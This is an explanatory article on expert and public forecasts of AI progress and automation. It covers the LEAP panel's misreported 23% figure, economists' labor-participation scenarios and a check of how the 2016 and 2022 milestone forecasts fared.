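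Anthropic has also surveyed people who use its products. The Decoder reported the result in *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. US workers as a whole gave a much lower share, 28%, even for 2030. People who find Claude useful are more likely to use it, so the users' answers can't stand for those of other workers.

### What a worker can learn from each format

None of these percentages is the chance that a particular worker will lose her job. Suppose machines take over 80% of the hours in an accountant's work. Each set of accounts then needs a fifth of the human time, and a firm with the same number of clients needs a fifth of the accountants. If lower prices bring in five times as much work, the firm needs as many accountants as before. When machines take over a share *s* of the hours, employment stays the same only if the amount of work grows by a factor of 1/(1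 − *s*). For the 28% that US workers expect, the amount of work would have to grow by 39%.

Anthropic's staff seem to make a similar distinction. They expected AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030, yet NDTV reports that 95% of them expected the company to have more employees within a year. But according to IT之家, most expected US unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% when the study came out. In both groups, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

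An estimate of the share of work that machines will do can help an accountant decide what to learn next, particularly if the survey breaks it down by task. She might find that experts expect machines to be able to prepare tax returns soon, but not to deal with an angry client. She couldn't learn this from a date for the automation of her whole occupation. Two groups of experts could both give 2060 as that date, even if one expects little change before 2055 and the other expects machines to do 80% of the work by 2030.

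A school leaver choosing between two careers can use occupation scores to see which one more closely resembles work that experts consider automatable, even if no survey has asked when machines will be able to do either job. But she can't tell from the scores whether the difference will matter during her working life. Because the scores don't include dates, they are also hard to refute. If machines still can't do an occupation 20 years after it was scored at 0.9, a defender of the score can say that they will do it later.

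A date with a probability is more useful for planning than an occupation score. Truck drivers aged 25 and 55 have the same score, but a 50% chance that AI will do their job by 2045 should worry only the younger one, assuming the chance is small before the older one retires. Such forecasts can also be tested when their dates arrive, at least as a group. Estimates of the share of work AI will do have the same advantages if they come with a year, as in the surveys by Gruetzemacher, Hertog and Anthropic.

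These forecasts all concern what machines could do, but a worker may care more about what employers already use them for. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* proposes a score for this called observed exposure. An occupation scores higher if AI could in theory speed up its tasks and people already use Claude for them at work, especially if they hand over the whole task. The score can rise as use spreads, even if the technology stays the same. But it counts only the use of Claude, so an occupation whose members prefer another company's AI will look less exposed than it is.

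## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and a misreported percentage

Most of the surveys described so far questioned each person only once and asked about events decades away, so a forecast of 2061 from the 2016 survey, for example, can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to address both problems. It sends the same people five or six questions about once a month, and the answers to some of them will be known within a year.

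*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys, or waves. The paper's headline results included a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, although the institute had not asked the panel to estimate that chance.

### Who sits on the panel

The institute looked for the experts policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. AI Impacts invites anyone who has published at one of six venues. LEAP also includes some of the people AI Impacts has trouble finding, since 20 of the 76 industry panelists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

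Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's list, 280 (7%) had completed a survey. The panel's other 59 experts probably joined mostly through recommendations. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the original invitees but 8% of those who answered the first wave. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

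Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers, so that each lab employee counted about twice and each effective altruist about half. The weights hardly changed the results, which is reassuring, but weighting can't show whether the lab employees who joined the panel think like those who didn't.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had already taken an active part in the institute's studies. Weighting makes them resemble the US population in age, education, income and party, but they are probably more used to thinking in percentages than most Americans.

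| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 339 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Standard payment per survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all see the same questions and background data, so wording can't explain why their answers differ. On most questions the public expects slower progress than the experts do. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress in the first three waves. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert, contrary to the common belief that economists are more sceptical than industry staff.

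The number of experts who completed the panel's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. If sceptics were more likely to drop out, the panel's forecasts would move earlier even if no one changed their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute can avoid this problem by comparing only people who answered both times. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. It reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the means rose only slightly, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point and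 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. AI Impacts can't measure such individual changes when it surveys a new sample each time.

### How the institute scores forecasts

LEAP offers prizes for accuracy and calculates them with proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive.

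This works only if the outcome becomes known, so the institute includes questions that it can settle soon. In spring 2026, for example, it asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. The institute can check that forecast in January 2027. Respondents also gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

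Murphy and colleagues hope to find out whether people who make accurate short-range forecasts have different views about the distant future. If they do, readers could give those people's long-range forecasts more weight. But someone who is good at predicting next year's test results may have no special insight into the 2050s, and nobody can check that until then.

The bars in AI Impacts' timeline charts merge each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues separate the two using LEAP panelists' low, middle and high estimates for quantities such as work hours. For example, if one panelist expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15, the average of their individual variances is 125 (half of 5² + 15²), and the variance between their two estimates is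 100. Individual uncertainty accounts for 125/225, or 56%, of the total. Across all the questions about quantities in the first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total among experts, and disagreement for 51%.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

The institute planned to have the panel judge at the end of 2030 whether AI progress had been slow or rapid, because no official statistic will show this. It asked panelists to predict that judgment after reading descriptions of three possible worlds. In the "rapid" one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures by itself.

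The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match. On average, experts predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", leaving 49% for "moderate". But when Murphy and colleagues released their paper on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025). She compared it to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance.

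Two hypothetical panelists, Ana and Ben, both answer 23%. Ana is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Ben expects the panel to be unanimous, with a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share for "rapid" | 23% | 23% |
| Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | 0% | 23% |
| Chance that nobody chooses "rapid" | 0% | 77% |

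Ana gives "rapid" no chance of getting the most votes because the other 77% of the panel must choose between two scenarios, so one of them will get at least 38.5%. The sentence in the paper would describe Ben's view of the vote correctly and Ana's wrongly, but the institute can't tell their answers apart.

Ben answers 23%, even though he is sure that the share will be either zero or 100%, because of the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, according to the blogger titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). If Ben answers *x*, his expected penalty is 0.23 × (100 − x)² + 0.77 × x², which is smallest when x is 23. If the penalty were the size of the miss, his best answer would be zero. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during the survey.

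Predicting the panel's vote, even perfectly, is different from predicting AI progress, because the panel may misjudge what has happened. In an example adapted from titotal, Carla expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress is not. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should predict that 36% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). If she instead predicts that 23% will choose it, she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2).

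Murphy and colleagues had added to the confusion with a footnote describing the 23% as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". titotal argues that if the question's writers could mix up the chance of rapid progress, the chance of a vote for "rapid" and a share of the vote, many respondents probably did too. The question and its three scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had answered it, admitted he hadn't noticed that it was about a share of the panel.

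Nobody therefore knows what the 23% measures. If most panelists skimmed the instructions and gave their own chance of rapid progress, the original sentence was roughly right by accident. If they followed the instructions, it could be far off.

### The institute's correction

Bouchard pointed out the wording of the question on 14 November 2025, and on 20 November she argued that the answers might not be probabilities. Replying under her post, Connacher Murphy at first defended calling them probabilities, citing research on asking people to predict their peers' answers. The only change he agreed to was adding that "rapid" was the best match of three options. The institute changed its position after titotal took up the argument. By 2 December the paper stated that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

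The institute still defended the design of the question. If researchers ask only for the chance of rapid progress, people may disagree in 2030 about whether it happened, and nobody can score the answers. Ezra Karger, another co-author, argued that predicting the panel's verdict separates a person's stubborn opinions from what experts as a group will conclude.

titotal accepts that some questions have to be scoreable but replies that one number can't separate the two things. A panelist who predicts a 50% share may think AI has an even chance of rapid progress, or may think the panel will vote at random whatever happens. titotal's solution is to ask first for the panelist's own chance of rapid progress. The institute could then ask how likely "rapid" is to be the most common choice and, if progress really is rapid, what share of the panel will say so. It could score the answers about the panel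 and still learn what each expert believes about AI.

Karger also objected that the mistake affected none of the paper's five main findings, each of which is supported by other evidence. titotal agrees that the mistake concerns only one of 18 questions and doesn't invalidate the rest. But this question came closest to asking whether AI will transform the world by 2030, so people were most likely to repeat its result.

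### How much progress counts as "slow"

The correction does not address Bouchard's first complaint, which was about the "slow" scenario. Even in that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario describes a world in which AI hardly improves. Bouchard worries that the label "slow" suggests to respondents that this is the least progress they should expect, and so pushes their answers towards faster progress.

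Murphy replied that the question asked only for the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that respondents had given "slow" only 28%, so most of them can't have found it too ambitious.

Bouchard answered that results from a single version of a question can't rule out an effect of its wording. AI Impacts found the gap between its dates for all tasks and all jobs only because it had asked about both. Her point is a good reason to test other descriptions, but it isn't evidence that this one biased the answers.

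The label has caused confusion. Murphy and colleagues summarised the 28% as a chance that progress "will plateau at close-to-current levels", which is a poor description of a scenario in which robots can load dishwashers.

### An 80% chance of AGI, and 2050 if it comes

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The outcome again depends on the panel's opinion, but this time panelists estimated the chance of a majority, so Ana and Ben would have given different answers.

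The definition of AGI given earlier is demanding because a system must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers would not qualify if it fell short in even one other office job.

The experts' median forecasts were an 80% chance that the event happens and, if it does, a date of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, both assuming that the event happens. For a single forecaster who held all these views, multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

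| By the year | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This forecaster thinks it more likely than not that there will be no agreed AGI by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, that happens in 2057 or 2058. A headline that gives 2050 without the condition puts her 50% date seven or eight years too early.

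The table describes a single person, and the group's numbers could differ. Suppose three panelists give chances of 80%, 95% and 60% that a majority will agree before 2100, and conditional chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it will do so by 2050. The medians are again 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 16%, 47.5% and 54%, so the median is 47.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

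Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. A single forecaster with those two numbers would give a 40% chance by 2047. Superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts in the 2025 waves, but they gave the earlier date here, as they did for METR's eight-hour tasks.

All these dates refer to when panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives or before it does. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical, and respondents had to imagine who would be voting.

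### The economists' forecasts for three scenarios

Several of the researchers behind LEAP used the same kind of scenarios to ask how AI would affect the US economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) completed it, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample.

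On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow AI progress by 2030, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average of 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

Respondents then forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. They gave one forecast that took everything into account and one for each scenario, assuming it happened. The first row of this table shows the combined weights from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study.

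| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Participation in 2030, overall | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation in 2030, if rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

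(The paper's text gives 59.3% for economists in the rapid scenario in 2030, but its chart and the institute's summary both have 59.1%.)

Economists expected participation of 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050 if progress is slow. A consistent forecaster's overall figure should be roughly the average of her forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. If she held the economists' other figures, she would therefore expect participation of about 61% in 2030 and 58.5% in 2050 in the moderate scenario.

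Participation falls even with slow progress, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore estimate AI's effect in 2050 from the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, which is 4.2 percentage points. That is about 11 million of today's adults, which they round to 10 million "lost jobs". The phrase is imprecise because the participation rate includes unemployed people who are looking for work, so the estimate covers only people who have left the labor force. It also applies only to the rapid scenario, which economists considered unlikely.

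Economists were also very unsure about what would happen under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute gives their 80% range for participation in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive, so they would still disagree about jobs even if everyone knew that progress would be rapid.

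#### Whether the weights are probabilities

The 14% appears to be a probability, because Karger and colleagues write that they collected each respondent's "subjective probability that the world will end up in each of these scenarios". They also checked that each person's three weights added up to 100%, but that doesn't show the weights are probabilities, since the predicted shares of a vote in LEAP add up to 100% too.

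But elsewhere in the paper they explain that participants had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match. If so, the 14% is still a chance, unlike LEAP's 23%, but it is the chance that the experts would pick "rapid". That equals the chance that "rapid" really is the best match only if respondents trusted the experts to choose correctly.

The difference between 14% and 23% doesn't necessarily mean that LEAP's panelists expect faster progress. Someone could give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 75% of LEAP's panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her correct answer to LEAP's question would then be 23% (0.14 × 0.75 + 0.86 × 0.15).

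### Much earlier dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects far faster progress than the median LEAP expert. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Timing may explain part of the contrast with LEAP's 2050, since LEAP's panel answered six months earlier. An easier definition can't explain it, because their system has to beat top experts at virtually all tasks. They were influenced most by a newer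 METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

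## How the forecasts have fared so far

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave 20 of 32 milestones at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so many of the forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* that AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones, and Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities counted ten.

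### Ten forecasts and what became of them

Seven of the forecasts in this table are among the 20. Respondents expected AI to do mathematics research and write a bestseller much later, and truck driving was one of the survey's occupations.

| Forecast from 2016 | 50% year | Alexander | Levermore | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met | Met | Met |
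| Write a simple Python program from a specification | 2024 | Met | Met | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | Met | Unmet | Met |
| Answer open-ended "easily Googleable" questions | 2026 | Met | Met | Met, on a lenient reading |
| Translate as well as an amateur | 2024 | Unmet | Unmet | Disputed |
| Do mathematics research | 2059 | Unmet | Unmet | Disputed |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | Unmet | Unmet | Not demonstrated |
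| Win at Angry Birds | 2019 | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet when last graded |
| Replace truck drivers | 2027 | — | — | Unmet |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | Unmet | Unmet | Not demonstrated |

The poker milestone is the easiest to grade. A program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019.

To meet the Python milestone, a system would have to write a short, readable program that sorts a list, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. AI now does much harder programming. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 the best system solved 80.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in Python software. A strict grader could still object that a language model has been trained on many copies of quicksort, so it isn't working from the examples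 alone.

The essay milestone required AI to write an essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore judged that the AI of early 2023 had not met it. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a repost of his article, one reader gave an essay by GPT-3.5 "a 5 - maybe a 6", short of a high mark. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4 did meet the milestone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also counts it as met within months of the 2022 survey. The plagiarism requirement is harder to judge now because some detectors look for machine-written text. In 2016 a plagiarism detector looked for copying, and an essay can pass that test but fail the newer one.

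AI had to answer "any" open-ended question, such as when home insurance covers a new roof, better than an expert with internet access. Both graders accepted ChatGPT's answers, which they could not have done if one wrong answer were enough to fail.

It is harder to assess whether AI has met the translation milestone. Levermore and Alexander both judged it unmet in 2023, and systems have improved since. Researchers usually compare machine translations with professional ones, but the milestone requires only an amateur's level. A system could do worse than professionals and still meet it, so a fair test would compare the system with amateurs translating the same texts.

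The forecasts for mathematics were far too late. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The median respondent asked for a probability had given the milestone only a 5% chance by 2026, and few people would now defend the forecast of 2059. The milestone is arguably still unmet under its full wording, since machines must do this "routinely and autonomously" and top journals can take years to judge a proof.

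Progress on physical work has been slower. In August 2025 the robot maker Figure showed a humanoid folding towels, but the milestone is to match a clothing-store employee, who has to fold many kinds of items. In May 2025 Aurora announced that its driverless trucks were carrying freight between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. One motorway route is only a small part of what truck drivers do, and the question also required machines to be cheaper than drivers. The 50% year for truck driving is 2027, so the forecast isn't late yet.

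A bestselling novel written by AI isn't overdue either. Respondents who were asked how likely it was within ten years typically said 1%. A success might also go unnoticed, since an author who used AI to write one would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

### Why graders disagree

An AI's public success at a task proves that the task is feasible, but a laboratory might be able to do a task within a year even if no AI has publicly done it. Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, had one of the earliest forecast dates on the list, yet no AI had beaten the best human players by 2023. The game may be harder than it looks, or no leading laboratory may have thought it worth a year's work.

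Levermore counted a milestone as feasible on a given date if some system publicly passed it within the following year. He says this probably makes his count too low, since laboratories don't publish everything they can do.

The one-year allowance also affects when a milestone counts as met. ChatGPT came out about three months after AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey. If ChatGPT met the essay milestone, a laboratory could have built such a system within a year of that summer, so by definition the milestone was already feasible while respondents were estimating when it would be.

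Sometimes a system does something close to the task. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players in matches made public in January 2019, but it took its information from the game's software, while the question specified a video of the screen. Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and one other milestone within days of publishing. Alexander's article lists transcribing speech and creating a video from a new angle as achieved in its table for the 2016 forecasts, but as not achieved in its table for the 2022 forecasts.

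Cost causes confusion too. A robot that folded shirts at $50 each would meet the laundry milestone, but a grader who looked only at what shops use would not realize the milestone had been met.

### What a good record would look like

If the respondents' probabilities were sound, more than ten of the 20 milestones should have arrived by mid-2026, because some had much better than even chances. For each milestone, the median answers in AI Impacts' results imply a ten-year chance under each of the two question formats. Averaging the two chances for each milestone and adding up the averages gives a rough expected total of about 12.

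Eight of the 20 were already on Levermore's list in 2023, and the essay brings the total to nine. The other 11 include translation, reading text aloud like a voice actor, recognising an object from a single picture, several games, laundry and Lego. Counting only the first three of these as met would raise the total to 12. Neither total would be surprising, because even if 20 milestones were independent and each had exactly a 50% chance, between six and 14 would be met in 96% of cases.

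The milestones are related, though, so the total is even less informative. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT alone met five of them. If language models had come three years later, all five would probably have been late.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated events and 1 for events that always happen or fail together. If every pair of the 20 milestones had a correlation of 0.2, the total would tell us about as much as four independent milestones:

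20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4

The 0.2 is only an illustration, but four coin tosses are too few to judge a forecaster by. A single result, such as AI writing an essay earlier than forecast or a laundry robot arriving later, is even weaker evidence.

#### Levermore's check

Levermore used the answers of respondents who were asked to name years. He took the chances they had given for five and a half years after the survey and added one year for a laboratory to build the system, reaching February 2023. Sorting his verdicts by those chances gives a simple test of calibration, or whether events given a certain probability happen about that often.

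| Chance given | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Milestones with higher chances did arrive more often. Levermore estimates that respondents expected about nine in total, against the ten he counted.

Levermore also calculated the forecasts' average squared error, known as the Brier score. Respondents scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. When he made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, the score worsened to 0.27, and when he shortened every wait by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29. Respondents therefore had the overall pace about right.

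The respondents did less well at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving each of the 32 milestones the same 28% chance, for an expected total of nine, would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the respondents' score. Levermore's method is somewhat unfair to them, because he rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. He judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

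Alexander was more impressed. He found that six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six later, and that only Angry Birds had fallen outside the range between respondents' 10% and 90% years. (He calls this a 90% interval, but it contains 80% of the probability.) He marvelled that in 2016 they had predicted 2023 for the school essay, which he graded as exactly right. But that date came only from the people asked for a year, and the date from those asked for probabilities was 13 years later.

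### The same questions in 2022

The 2022 survey's record suggests that the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck. Alexander judged that AI had reached nine of the milestones by early 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

AI had already reached some of these milestones before the survey. Respondents expected it to reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus had done so. Alexander considers whether it was unfair to ask about things AI had already done, since respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. But they also expected the five milestones that ChatGPT met a few months later to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones was almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

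Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty. They would say "five to ten years" for a task that seems moderately hard whether they were asked in 2016 or in 2022. If respondents had given the same number of years in both surveys, every date would have been six years later in the second. The median date was three years later, halfway between that and no change.

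This habit would have produced good forecasts in 2016, when many moderately hard tasks really were five to ten years away, and bad ones in 2022. Anyone who uses the 2016 results to argue that AI researchers forecast well has to explain why a very similar group did so badly six years later, though the 2016 respondents may still have had some insight.

### Forecasts for the next year or two

Forecasts of test scores are easier to grade than forecasts of milestones, because tests produce a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. Across that result and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given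 the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their mistake about AI therefore didn't come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found a similar pattern on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated other measures, such as computing power.

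#### A coding test with 15 problems

The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in late 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

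The percentages make the forecast error look more precise than it is, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment below the article. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 14% forecast for 2026 amounts to about two, so the forecast was off by about three problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, though between them they had solved three different ones. The panel still underestimated progress, but 15 problems are too few to calculate a reliable rate of improvement.

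AI also quickly came close to the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours on METR's test of software tasks by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

#### People who expected fast progress

The 421 people who took part in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) did better. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, they made predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the forecasters as mostly junior people in AI who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

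| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
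| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Two rows have a range because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open.)

Forecasters were close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were much less accurate on revenue. Epoch AI points out that the starting figure they saw was several months old, and that the companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

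The success on the tests of forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 doesn't show that they will be right about 2030. They made bolder forecasts on the tests than those who expected HLMI later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

#### Todd's comparison

Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers about 18 months and includes his own forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

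He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed that it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He had also expected scores to rise by the same number of percentage points in each period. On that assumption, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months will reach 6% six months later, but it may double again to 8%, then to 16% and 32%.

The public did about as badly as the superforecasters in Todd's comparison. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as they predicted. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and most concern tests and revenue, where AI did well. Most forecasters expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

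The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, four years later than the 2023 group had said. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

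Other experts had been less sceptical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the solution holds up, AI solved the problem 14 years before that date.

### Predictions before the surveys

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

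Alexander mentions a similar saying, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will have retired by then.

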